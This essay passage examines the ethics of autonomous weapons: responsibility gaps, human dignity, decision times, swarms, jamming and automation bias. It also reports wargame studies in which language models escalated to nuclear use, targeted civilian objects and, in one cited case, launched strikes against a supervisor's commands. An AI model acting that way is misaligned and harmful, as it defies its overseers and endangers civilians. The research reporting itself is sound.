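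The consensus rule strengthens states that are content with existing law. Any of them can demand a weaker phrase, and the others must choose between that phrase and no text at all. But whatever the group adopts has the agreement of the United States, Russia, China and Israel, which are among the countries most likely to build and use these weapons. Even a vague requirement of human judgment is harder for them to dismiss once they have accepted it.

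Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the Convention, and Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly. Governments went outside the Convention to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after talks within it had failed to produce a ban. Both treaties made the weapons less acceptable, and most states joined. The United States, Russia and China joined neither, and several of Russia's European neighbours have recently left the mine treaty because they fear an invasion. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise set clear rules on human control but bind mainly the states least likely to need them.

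## Is it wrong in itself to let a machine decide to kill?

Some philosophers think it is wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, even if the weapon is lawful and obeys every rule. They argue that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the deaths, or that the victims deserve more respect than a machine can show. Others argue that machines could be more humane than soldiers, so it might be wrong to keep them off the battlefield. The objections are strongest against weapons that select people as targets or act in ways nobody can predict, and much weaker against a ship's gun that fires at missiles.

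### Who answers for the deaths

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft run by advanced AI that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The aircraft knew what it was attacking and had a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow, a philosopher, argues that in this case there is nobody to put on trial:

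1. A side may kill in war only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths.
2. It is fair to blame people only for what they controlled or could have foreseen.
3. Neither the programmers nor the commander can control or foresee what a highly autonomous weapon will do.
4. Blaming the weapon makes no sense, because nobody can punish a machine.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon.

Philosophers call this lack of anyone to blame a responsibility gap. Sparrow defends the first premise as the least we owe an enemy, because killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin. On the third premise, Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The fourth premise assumes that punishment requires suffering. An army can dismantle a drone, but this punishes the drone only if it can suffer in a way that might move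 people to pity.

Sparrow did not apply the argument to the weapons of 2007, which resembled long-range artillery. An officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place and is responsible if it does. Most of today's autonomous weapons still fit that description. A drone that compares a camera image with stored vehicle types has no reasons of its own. Agents built on large language models, which interpret evidence and choose their next step, come closer to the machines Sparrow had in mind.

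One objection is that armies already hold commanders responsible for subordinates they cannot fully control. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, set out in Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, commanders are liable for a subordinate's war crime if they knew or should have known of it and failed to prevent or punish it. A soldier has far more freedom to disobey than a drone has, so it seems odd that a commander could answer for soldiers but not for drones.

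But the doctrine does not fit autonomous weapons neatly, because it makes a commander share responsibility for a crime that someone else committed, and a drone cannot commit a crime. In a 2013 report, Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, also asked whether commanders would understand a robot's programming well enough to deserve criminal punishment. A careful commander may be surprised the first time a new weapon attacks surrendering soldiers, but a commander who sends it out again unchanged cannot claim surprise if it does the same thing.

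A better answer is to hold people liable for fielding and launching the weapon, because they controlled those decisions. *Killer Robots*, an article in the US magazine Reason, describes a dispute among lawyers over this. Opponents of autonomous weapons say a commander could not be directly liable because the robot acted independently. The law professor Peter Margulies disagrees, as does another scholar, Hollis, who argues that states and their representatives could be held responsible for deploying such robots just as they are for their troops.

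Suppose tests show that a drone attacks the wrong vehicle in one mission out of 200. Nobody can foresee which mission will go wrong, but the commander and the officials who approved the drone can know in advance that launching 200 of them carries about a 63 percent chance of at least one wrong attack. They can answer for taking that risk, much as an artillery officer does.

Sparrow thinks it becomes unfair to blame the officer as weapons become more autonomous, and compares such weapons to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes real choices, so the adult who gave the order does not control what happens, yet the child is too young to be blamed. Sparrow expects intelligent weapons to stay in this middle position for the foreseeable future. However, people severely blame adults for sending children into battle at all. That fits Sparrow's conclusion that sending such a fighter is wrong, but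 it undermines the claim that nobody is left to blame.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a 2017 paper, rejects the middle position and finds nothing wrong in principle with autonomous weapons. *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (Oxford Uehiro Centre, 2017), by the same author, argues that a machine that truly made its own decisions would be a new kind of moral being. With anything less, there are no killer robots, "just us", because people are doing the killing.

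A smaller gap in responsibility remains, because the makers, testers and commander may all take reasonable care and the weapon may still do something no test predicted. Heyns suggested naming a responsible person before the weapon is used, splitting responsibility among several people, or requiring recordings and a review of every lethal attack. Someone who agrees in advance to answer for a weapon has at least had the chance to refuse. Recordings would help less with drones that fly without a radio link and never come back.

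### The approver as crumple zone

Requiring a person to approve each attack ensures that someone always said yes, but it may only supply a person to blame rather than close the gap in responsibility. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

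One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with. They made serious mistakes, and public discussion focused on those more than on the design that had left the pilots as the backup for a machine.

A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes a commander in a similar position. At 2:47 am, an ally's AI model recommends a strike with a confidence score of 0.94. The intelligence behind it comes from 16 hours of work by foreign officers the commander has never met. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The strike goes well, but if it had killed a family, the commander would have had to answer for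 the kind of recommendation that commanders "neither built nor reviewed, and cannot fully audit".

Investigators would find the commander's name on the approval, but they would have more trouble finding out who labelled the training images, who set the confidence threshold, and who decided that 90 seconds was enough. Sparrow noticed the same problem in 2007 with fighter pilots who rely on software to mark other aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot decides to fire, but if the mark is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot should be held responsible for the death.

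Some approvers do deserve the blame, such as a commander who had doubts and could have sent a drone for a second look but did not bother. Blame depends partly on what the approver could have found out in the time available and whether refusing was a real option. The Australian article, which draws on its writer's experience of such a room, reminds officers that they can say no. If an approver had no real chance to check or refuse, whoever designed the procedure that way deserves the blame.

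### Killed by something that cannot grasp death

The argument from dignity would apply even if someone could be held accountable for every death. Its premise is that anyone who takes a human life, even an enemy soldier's, must first consider the worth of that life. Doing so requires some understanding of what it means to die, which machines lack. A machine that decides to kill therefore wrongs its victim, however lawful and accurate the attack.

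Heyns wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality" and should not have power over life and death. He argued that this objection, if sound, overrides everything else, including proof that the machines would save lives overall. The philosopher Peter Asaro makes a legal version of the argument, that humanitarian law implicitly requires a human decision to use lethal force and any death without one is arbitrary. Human Rights Watch objects that algorithms "reduce people to data points". Heyns used his harshest phrase, "affront to human dignity", about law enforcement, as ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) makes clear.

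Older weapons also kill without understanding anything. An artillery crew fires at map coordinates 20 kilometres away and kills a cook they didn't know was there. If dignity requires someone to consider each victim, artillery violates it too. If someone only has to consider the attack as a whole, a commander who sends an autonomous drone into a valley can meet the requirement. Heyns wrote that "a human being somewhere" must decide to initiate lethal force, which could mean either.

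A pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft beyond sight sees only a symbol on a screen, so the victim is a data point for the human as well as for a machine. Still, the pilot knows that there is probably a person in that aircraft and can hesitate. On this view, respect for the victim lies in the thought given to the decision. An officer who approves forty targets in ten minutes gives each very little thought, so a rule requiring human approval does not guarantee that respect.

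Mines are the best comparison for defenders of the argument. An anti-personnel mine kills whoever steps on it, and nobody has made a decision about that person. Heyns counts this among the reasons for banning land mines, and Sparrow says that nobody takes responsibility for who gets killed by such weapons. Defenders can consistently condemn both mines and autonomous weapons. But land mines were banned at least as much because they maim civilians years after a war, and sea mines remain lawful.

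Amanda Sharkey (2018) concludes from such comparisons that opponents of autonomous weapons should not rely on dignity alone, because other weapons also compromise it and the concept is ambiguous. That seems right, but the comparisons miss one difference between a drone and a shell. Software that checks a person against a target profile and attacks if they match has classified that particular person as someone to kill, which a shell does not do. Sparrow (2016) takes a related approach in *Robots and respect*, weighing the ethical case for autonomous targeting in specific settings against an objection based on respect.

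Understood this way, the argument applies strongly to a sentry gun that shoots at intruders and hardly at all to a ship's gun that shoots at missiles. The Red Cross makes nearly the same distinction in its treaty proposal. Tank crews are a hard case for both the argument and the proposal.

Soldiers do not always respect their victims either, and a soldier who kills in a rage hardly weighs the worth of a life. Heyns replies that people can also do better than the law demands, for example by sparing an enemy they could lawfully shoot. A machine built to meet the legal minimum would never do so. This gives combatants a good reason to prefer a human enemy, but civilians, who should not be targets at all, have more reason to prefer whichever attacker makes fewer mistakes.

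### Soldiers, robots and My Lai

Ronald Arkin, a US roboticist, argues that some of the crimes soldiers commit in real wars come from fear, anger or revenge, which robots do not feel. A robot also has no need to protect itself, so it can approach an unknown person whom a frightened soldier might shoot on sight, and fire only if that person attacks. According to Heyns's report, Arkin proposed building an "ethical governor" into military robots, software meant to keep them within humanitarian law. If such robots obeyed the law better than soldiers do, the duty to choose the less harmful weapon might require armed forces to use them.

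In *Military AI*, Probasco and Jang (2025) consider what a machine might have done at My Lai. On 16 March 1968, US soldiers under Lieutenant William Calley killed between 175 and 500 people, mostly old men, women and children, in that Vietnamese village. Hugh Thompson, a US helicopter pilot, saw the killing from the air, landed several times to help the villagers and confronted Calley. Thompson then went to bring people out of a bunker and told his crew to shoot any American soldiers who fired on them.

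Calley's company had suffered dozens of casualties, and robots would not have wanted revenge for them. But the soldiers also had a faulty intelligence report that an enemy unit was in the village. A robot given the same report might also have attacked, unless it could recognise that the villagers were not fighters.

Probasco and Jang imagine a "Thompson drone" that recognises civilians and intervenes. The mildest version, a coach, sends the soldiers a message that they can ignore. A stronger version also tells headquarters if an officer ignores the message. The extreme version, an enforcer, threatens to shoot, as Thompson did. Probasco and Jang do not recommend the enforcer, but they point out that an officer like Calley could ignore a coach or shoot it down.

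An enforcer would have to decide by itself to kill soldiers on its own side, so the strongest protection against a massacre would be an autonomous weapon that targets people. A coach needs no weapon, and software that recognises civilians better than a soldier does could block a human's attack without being able to start one. Arkin's argument is therefore a much stronger case for letting machines stop attacks than for letting them start attacks. Remote control already takes the operator out of danger, which removes much of the fear. The remaining case for full autonomy applies mainly where the radio link fails or a person would be too slow.

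### Would a machine refuse an unlawful order?

The idea of a combat AI that refuses to fight dates back to at least 2002, and researchers can now test how language models respond to unlawful requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave eight models 322 requests that openly called for violations of humanitarian law, including requests for advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90 percent of the requests, and the best refused over 98 percent. A language model would probably refuse a plainly worded order to kill villagers.

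Unlawful attacks are often harder to recognise than openly criminal requests, and a model that refuses such a request can evidently still choose an unlawful target itself. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent.

Newer models do better. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested models' legal compliance on 136 military scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.6 came first with a score of 92 percent. But it refused only 8.1 percent of requests, and across the models the refusal rate did not predict how well they followed the law. Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a drone's own computer, scored 31 percent. That is a problem for Arkin's hope, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot consult a large model elsewhere. Arkin's claim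 is also comparative, so a score of 92 percent supports it only if officers would do worse on the same scenarios.

Even a model with a perfect score would refuse only what its owner wants it to refuse. Heyns wrote that robots would not deliberately make civilians suffer "unless specifically programmed to do so", and a government that wants a massacre can program them that way. It can also remove the ethical governor by changing the software, but it could not have removed Thompson's conscience. *Crimes of Dispassion*, a paper on systematic killing, argues that calm does not guarantee humane conduct, and that autonomous weapons erode moral restraint by making killing more routine and dehumanising both their users and their victims.

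### Public opinion in nine countries

The law of war gives public opinion some weight. The Martens Clause, a long-standing rule that opponents of autonomous weapons often cite, appeals to the "dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties don't cover. A survey can at least show whether people share the philosophers' objections, although a majority can be wrong about what is moral.

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 adults online, 1,000 in each of nine countries, between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". Three uses were non-lethal, such as finding supply routes in satellite images, and three were lethal. Respondents also rated their agreement with moral statements on a scale from 1 to 7. These are the average ratings for the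 lethal uses and for the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control:

| Country | Identify targets for air strikes | Suggest attacks during combat | Destroy enemy units without human intervention | Agree that machines should never decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
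| Finland | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

Respondents in every country rated the fully autonomous lethal use lowest, but its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. The same people agreed strongly that machines should never decide about life and death. Many must therefore have endorsed that principle while giving a fairly good rating to a system that violates it.

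The wording of the question probably explains part of this. It described an AI-controlled "defence system" that destroys "enemy units" and didn't mention civilians or possible mistakes. Jungherr and colleagues expect that a question about an offensive weapon would bring out stronger moral opposition.

The averages may also overstate support. About 12 percent of respondents rated none of the six uses, mostly because they chose "cannot assess". People with strong moral objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to be among them. "Cannot assess" answers were most common in France, at 28.5 percent, and least common in China, at 6.6 percent.

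Principled opposition to lethal autonomy did affect how people rated fully autonomous killing, but the general belief that AI benefits society was about four times as strongly associated with those ratings. Across all six uses together, principled opposition made almost no difference. Support for a human decision may therefore weaken if people come to think better of AI in everyday life, even if nobody answers the moral objections.

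## Is there time for a human to decide?

The main military argument against requiring human approval is that some attacks happen too fast for a person to approve the response. This argument is very strong when a missile is about to hit a ship, but much weaker for a planned strike on people or a building, where an extra minute usually makes little difference to the attacker.

In its strongest form, the argument against requiring human approval rests on four situations. Some attacks arrive faster than a person can judge them. Others involve more targets than the defender has operators. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and the person who would approve its strike. And an army that waits for approval may face one that doesn't, and lose soldiers and civilians because of the delay.

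### Seven seconds

Suppose a missile flies low over the sea towards a ship at 850 metres a second, about two and a half times the speed of sound. The ship's radar first detects it at 25 kilometres, as it comes over the horizon. The missile will reach the ship in about 29 seconds (25,000 ÷ 850). If tracking it takes 12 seconds and the interceptor's flight takes 10, a person has about 7 seconds to decide whether to fire.

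The crew has those 7 seconds only if it is willing to hit the missile just as it reaches the ship. To destroy it 2 kilometres away, the crew has to fire more than 2 seconds earlier, which leaves about 5 seconds. There is no time for a second interceptor if the first one misses.

ARI, a US advocacy group on AI policy, cites research suggesting that people need about 3 seconds to form a minimal picture of a situation and keep improving it until about 7 seconds. Part of this research tested drivers of automated cars in a laboratory, and a road is easier to understand than a radar screen. In 7 seconds, an officer might notice that an object is climbing away from their ship, but could hardly find out whether an unidentified aircraft is an airliner. According to ARI, the operator of the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003 had less than 10 seconds to decide.

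Better equipment can give the crew more time to decide. If a radar aircraft detects the same missile at 50 kilometres, the crew has about 37 seconds. But a ship can't always have such an aircraft overhead, and some missiles are faster. So automatic fire is justified here, and the crew has to use its judgment earlier, when it sets the firing rules and switches on the automatic mode. ARI wants Congress to require at least 5 seconds for a human to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, but even its proposal exempts time-critical defences.

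A fast aircraft leaves the crew as little time to decide as a missile does, so the crew has good reason to limit automatic fire to objects that could only be missiles when airliners fly in the area.

### Forty drones

Most drones are slower than missiles, but they can come in large numbers. Suppose 40 drones arrive at regular intervals over 120 seconds, and a person needs 15 seconds to review each one. A single operator would have 3 seconds per drone. Reviewing all 40 takes 40 × 15 = 600 seconds of work, so the defender needs 600 ÷ 120 = 5 operators.

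The defender needs at least five operators, even if they share the work perfectly. If all 40 drones arrive within 30 seconds, the defender needs 20. Staffing even five posts day and night takes 20 people at every defended site, each working 42 hours a week. An attacker can probably add drones more cheaply than the defender can add trained staff.

Hill and Gerras (2026), who teach at the US Army War College, expect human approval to fail in this kind of war. They compare the operator to a factory worker at a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up. When many sensors and drones depend on each other, one late decision makes the next one out of date, so small delays add up. Overloaded operators then improvise by approving recommendations in bundles, accepting them without checking, or changing the software's settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. The army still believes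 that people are in control, but the machine is making the decisions under a procedure that nobody designed or tested. Hill and Gerras conclude that AI systems that kill without human intervention are "probably inevitable".

This prediction is based on how people cope with strain, not on measurements from a battle. It also depends on how many separate decisions an attack requires. If 40 drones fly in one formation from enemy territory, an officer can approve fire on the whole formation in 15 seconds. Or software could engage the 36 that are clearly hostile and show the four doubtful ones to one operator, who could decide on them in a minute. The weakness is that the software has to recognise which drones are doubtful.

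### When the radio link fails

If a drone needs approval for each target, an enemy can stop it from firing by jamming its radio link. ARI considers this the strongest operational argument for autonomy, because a drone that cannot act alone becomes useless just when the enemy is resisting. Ukrainian drones already finish some attacks on marked targets by themselves because of jamming.

But a jammer that blocks the request for approval also blocks an order to stop. If a bus pulls up beside the target, the commander cannot call off the drone. ARI uses the same facts to argue against fully autonomous attacks, because nobody can correct the weapon's mistakes once the link is gone.

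Armies also have ways to keep a person involved under jamming. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable, which limits their range but is unaffected by radio jamming. Approval also requires much less data than remote control. A pilot needs continuous video, but an officer approving a target may need only a still image and a way to send yes or no, which can sometimes get through when video cannot. The analyst Paul Scharre, quoted by ARI, argues that for many uses people would only have to authorise the targets, which would cause little delay.

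If no message gets through, the commander must either give up the attack or accept one that nobody can check. Accepting it is reasonable if the target is a tank that a pilot has already marked in an empty field. It is much harder to justify if the drone will search a town for something to attack.

### Hurry that commanders choose

A ship's crew cannot delay an incoming missile, but the attacker in a planned strike usually chooses when to strike. A weapons factory, for example, will still be there in ten minutes. There is less time when the target is a rocket launcher, which may drive off soon after firing. But if a drone needs four minutes to reach the launcher, an officer can review the target during the flight without delaying the strike.

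In planned strikes, the hurry often comes from the number of targets. Hill and Gerras illustrate their conveyor belt with Lavender, the Israeli system that flags people for possible attack. An intelligence officer who used it said of the targets, "You have another 36,000 waiting." But the army could decide how quickly to work through the list and how many of the people on it to attack. Reviewing 36,000 names for ten minutes each would take 6,000 hours, or about four 40-hour weeks for 38 reviewers.

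Commanders can have good reasons for a fast pace. An enemy attacked in many places at once has less chance to reorganise, and a shorter war may kill fewer people. According to ARI, defence analysts said that AI-supported targeting in the war with Iran let US forces strike at a pace that people alone could not have sustained. The same operations produced targeting errors, and ARI considers it unclear whether analysts had the capacity to assess the software's recommendations. A fast campaign may be worth some risk of error, but commanders choose the pace, so they have to weigh that risk and can't use the pace to excuse the errors.

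### A war that nobody meant to start

Firing without approval becomes more dangerous when both sides do it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of an AI-powered weapon that patrols a border, misreads warning shots as an attack, and returns fire.

Suppose the other side's border weapons are automatic too. They correctly detect incoming fire and shoot back. If each response takes 3 seconds, the two sides fire ten times between them in half a minute, probably before an officer on either side knows who fired first. Only the first weapon made a mistake, but both governments hear that the enemy is attacking, and soldiers may already be dead. With slower responses, an officer could have telephoned the other side before firing back.

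Stock markets have had a similar problem. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive US share prices down sharply within minutes. Prices began to recover after trading in an important futures market paused automatically for five seconds. Rival armies have no equivalent system that can pause both sides.

People also misread warning shots, and programmers can make a patrol robot retreat when fired on. The danger comes from letting automatic systems shoot back at people or launchers across a border. Shooting down an incoming missile is much less likely to widen a war, and it may calm a crisis, because leaders are under less pressure to retaliate if their ship survives.

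### Language models in crisis games

Armed forces may also ask AI whether to escalate a conflict. Researchers have studied how language models handle such questions by having them play national leaders in simulated crises.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment. In each game, eight copies of one model each led a fictional country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace negotiations to a nuclear attack. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack, and ran ten games per model in each of three starting situations.

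All five models escalated early in the game, and none showed a significant decline in escalation over the 14 days. In games that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10 to 26. Every model built up its armed forces, although it could have disarmed instead. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 used them in about 0.2 percent of its actions, and GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training, used them in about 7 percent.

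These models are now obsolete, and some of the fictional countries had conflicting goals from the start. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) ran a version of the game with a small model, Mistral-7B, and showed how much the set-up matters. Instructing the model to think about de-escalation before each move cut its average escalation score by 57 percent, and making its answers less random cut the score by 48 percent. They tested only this model. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a low score could mean that a country gave in too easily.

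Newer models still escalated when a game rewarded it. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as leaders of two nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides announced an intention, which could be a lie, and then simultaneously chose one of 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

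GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive when its games against the other models had a deadline. It lost all four open-ended games but won six of the eight with a deadline. Its median peak rose from 175 to 900 on Payne's scale, where 450 is tactical nuclear use and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. The deadline was a fixed number of turns, so the model did not have to think faster. It escalated because it would otherwise lose at a known moment. A model that seems cautious in tests without a deadline may therefore give very different advice when defeat is close.

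Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and in GPT-5.2's two cases the game's accident rule turned a lesser nuclear action into all-out war. The rule made 5 to 15 percent of nuclear-level actions more severe than the player had chosen, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident. Real accidents may be rarer, but they could also make a limited attack more severe than its commander ordered.

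Payne's percentages are rough because they come from only 21 games. The rules also favoured aggression, since the side that escalated further gained territory, and a side with enough territory won the game. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for advice on 151 scenarios written by experts, without a contest. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which gave about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, but recommended threatening to use them 8 to 22 percent of the time, depending on the model. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers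 for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States, a difference that may partly reflect the countries' real policies.

The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis questions, and on 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not others. An officer with time to ask the same question again might get the opposite advice. But no human experts answered the questions, so the results cannot show whether the models are more aggressive or less consistent than officials.

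A model's advice on using nuclear weapons can depend on the language of the question. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy a defenceless rival. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Five other models recommended it in at least two-thirds of runs in every language and situation. Touchent presented the crisis as a board game in which launching always won, and the instructions did not mention civilians, so these rates are weak evidence of what models would recommend in a real crisis. The difference between languages is more informative, because safety tests in English could miss it.

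One experiment did include people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the same four exercises as groups of students at US universities. In the first round, the model closest to the students made the same choice 54 percent of the time. In the second round, the closest model did so 33 percent of the time. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round, so escalation over time is not unique to AI. However, the participants were students rather than generals, and the second round compared only 45 decisions.

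In some simulations, AI agents launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The launch system itself must therefore be unable to fire without human approval, because telling a model to wait for approval is not enough.

Together, the experiments are weak evidence that AI is more warlike than people, but better evidence that its advice can change when the deadline or wording changes, or when the same question is asked again. That is a good reason to give leaders time to question such advice, and a decision to start or widen a war rarely has to be made in 7 seconds.

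### If the opponent drops the human step

A British defence official told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", as Semafor reported in June 2026. Other NATO countries are also debating whether to relax such limits. The official may be right about the adversaries, but it does not follow that Britain should copy them. The argument that it should goes like this:

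1. Two rival states can each keep human approval or drop it.
2. Each state would most like to drop it alone, because it would then be faster than its rival. Its next preference is that both keep it, then that both drop it. Keeping it alone is the worst outcome.
3. If the rival keeps approval, a state does better by dropping it.
4. If the rival drops approval, a state again does better by dropping it.
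5. Both states therefore drop it, although both would have preferred that both keep it.

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) gave language models the same ranking of outcomes, with "attack" in place of dropping approval. In each round, two players chose to attack or do nothing, and an attack ended the game. War broke out in 65 percent of the 80 games. When the players could exchange non-binding messages, the share fell to 42.5 percent. With three players, the share was 81 percent. When the players knew how many rounds there would be, every game ended in war.

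The game shows that talking can help even when each side is tempted to attack, though Chupilkin acknowledges that the models' behaviour is not evidence of what governments would do. Human approval would be harder to protect through talks, because a state can secretly change the software setting that makes a weapon wait, whereas an attack is visible at once.

The weakest point in the argument is the ranking in step 2, which holds only if dropping approval always brings a military advantage. Suppose a brigade makes 100 attacks a day with human approval, and 5 percent of them are on the wrong target. Without approval it makes 110 attacks a day, but 15 percent are on the wrong target. On average, it hits 93.5 correct targets a day instead of 95, and makes 16.5 wrong attacks instead of 5. The brigade does worse without approval, whether or not its opponent has dropped approval.

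The faster brigade would do better if it could make 200 attacks a day with the same 15 percent error rate. It would hit 170 correct targets, but also make 30 wrong attacks. Military pressure to drop approval would then be strong, even though many more civilians might die. So the argument depends on how much speed the army gains and how many errors the reviewers catch, and the army can't learn either from an opponent's choice.

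An opponent's choice matters more when it leaves the defender less time to respond. If an enemy sends fast, massed drones that attack without human approval, the defender may need to fire on them automatically. That need does not by itself justify letting the defender's own drones choose people to kill. The defender also keeps its duties to spare civilians when the enemy ignores them.

Competition can still lead states to drop human approval before anyone knows whether doing so helps. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that governments unsure how well AI weapons work may overestimate them for fear of investing too little, and may even seek a conflict to test them. Two rivals could then both drop approval because each wrongly expected the other to do it first.

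## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some of a machine's mistakes, and they do much better when they have information of their own and time to use it. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments and a few disasters. Armed forces publish almost nothing about how often their officers reject a machine's recommendation, or how often they are right to.

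### Silent failures and false alarms

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should have led a person to reject it. People make errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no warning, as when an officer overlooks a school that the targeting software did not flag. They make errors of commission when they follow the machine's wrong advice, as when an officer approves a strike on a school bus that the software labelled a troop carrier.

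In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task that included watching a set of gauges. Half the students had a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed attention and recommended a response. The gauges were always right, and the aid nearly always was. Students with the aid noticed only 59 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it noticed 97 percent. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

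These figures cover only the dozen times the aid failed, and an aid that seldom fails can still reduce total errors. But the students who had it evidently checked the gauges less, and the gauges were their only way to discover a failure. Experience did not solve the problem. In a simulator study published in 1998 by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, airline pilots missed more than half of the events that the automation failed to report.

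People also become less attentive when their job is mostly to watch. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer jump around a blank dial for two hours and report the occasional jump of twice the usual length. They missed about 15 percent of these longer jumps in the first half hour and about a quarter after that.

Rare problems are harder to spot than common ones. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with volunteers who searched simulated X-ray images of luggage for tools. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the bags contained one, but 30 percent when only one bag in 100 did. In 1,000 bags, that is 35 missed tools in the first case and 3 in the second. By analogy, reviewers of a more accurate machine probably miss fewer mistakes in total, but a larger share of them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin,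 2026) cites a 2016 review that found the same tendency with computer advice. People made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

### Ten aircraft, a few seconds each

In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. They tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft, with part of the picture hidden. In most rounds, after they answered, a teammate described as either an AI or a human analyst suggested an identification, and they could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether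 the suggestion was right.

People with the least AI experience were slightly inclined to reject an AI's advice. Those who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course on AI might therefore make some reviewers worse at catching its mistakes.

In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to identify it without help. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in 8.3 percent of cases, compared with 18.2 percent for the other group, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice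 scores. The researchers call this the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They suggest that training helped the cadets but acknowledge that the experiment cannot prove it.

The cadets were also more skilled, identifying 77 percent of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds. The public identified 52 percent, barely better than guessing, and someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice. The published rates make both groups look more resistant to the AI's mistakes than they were, because they include cases where the participant had already made the same mistake and had no correct answer to give up. If first answers in the test were about as accurate as in practice, cadets who started with a correct answer gave it up roughly 11 percent of the time when the AI was wrong (8.3 ÷ 0.77), and the public did so 35 percent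 of the time (18.2 ÷ 0.52).

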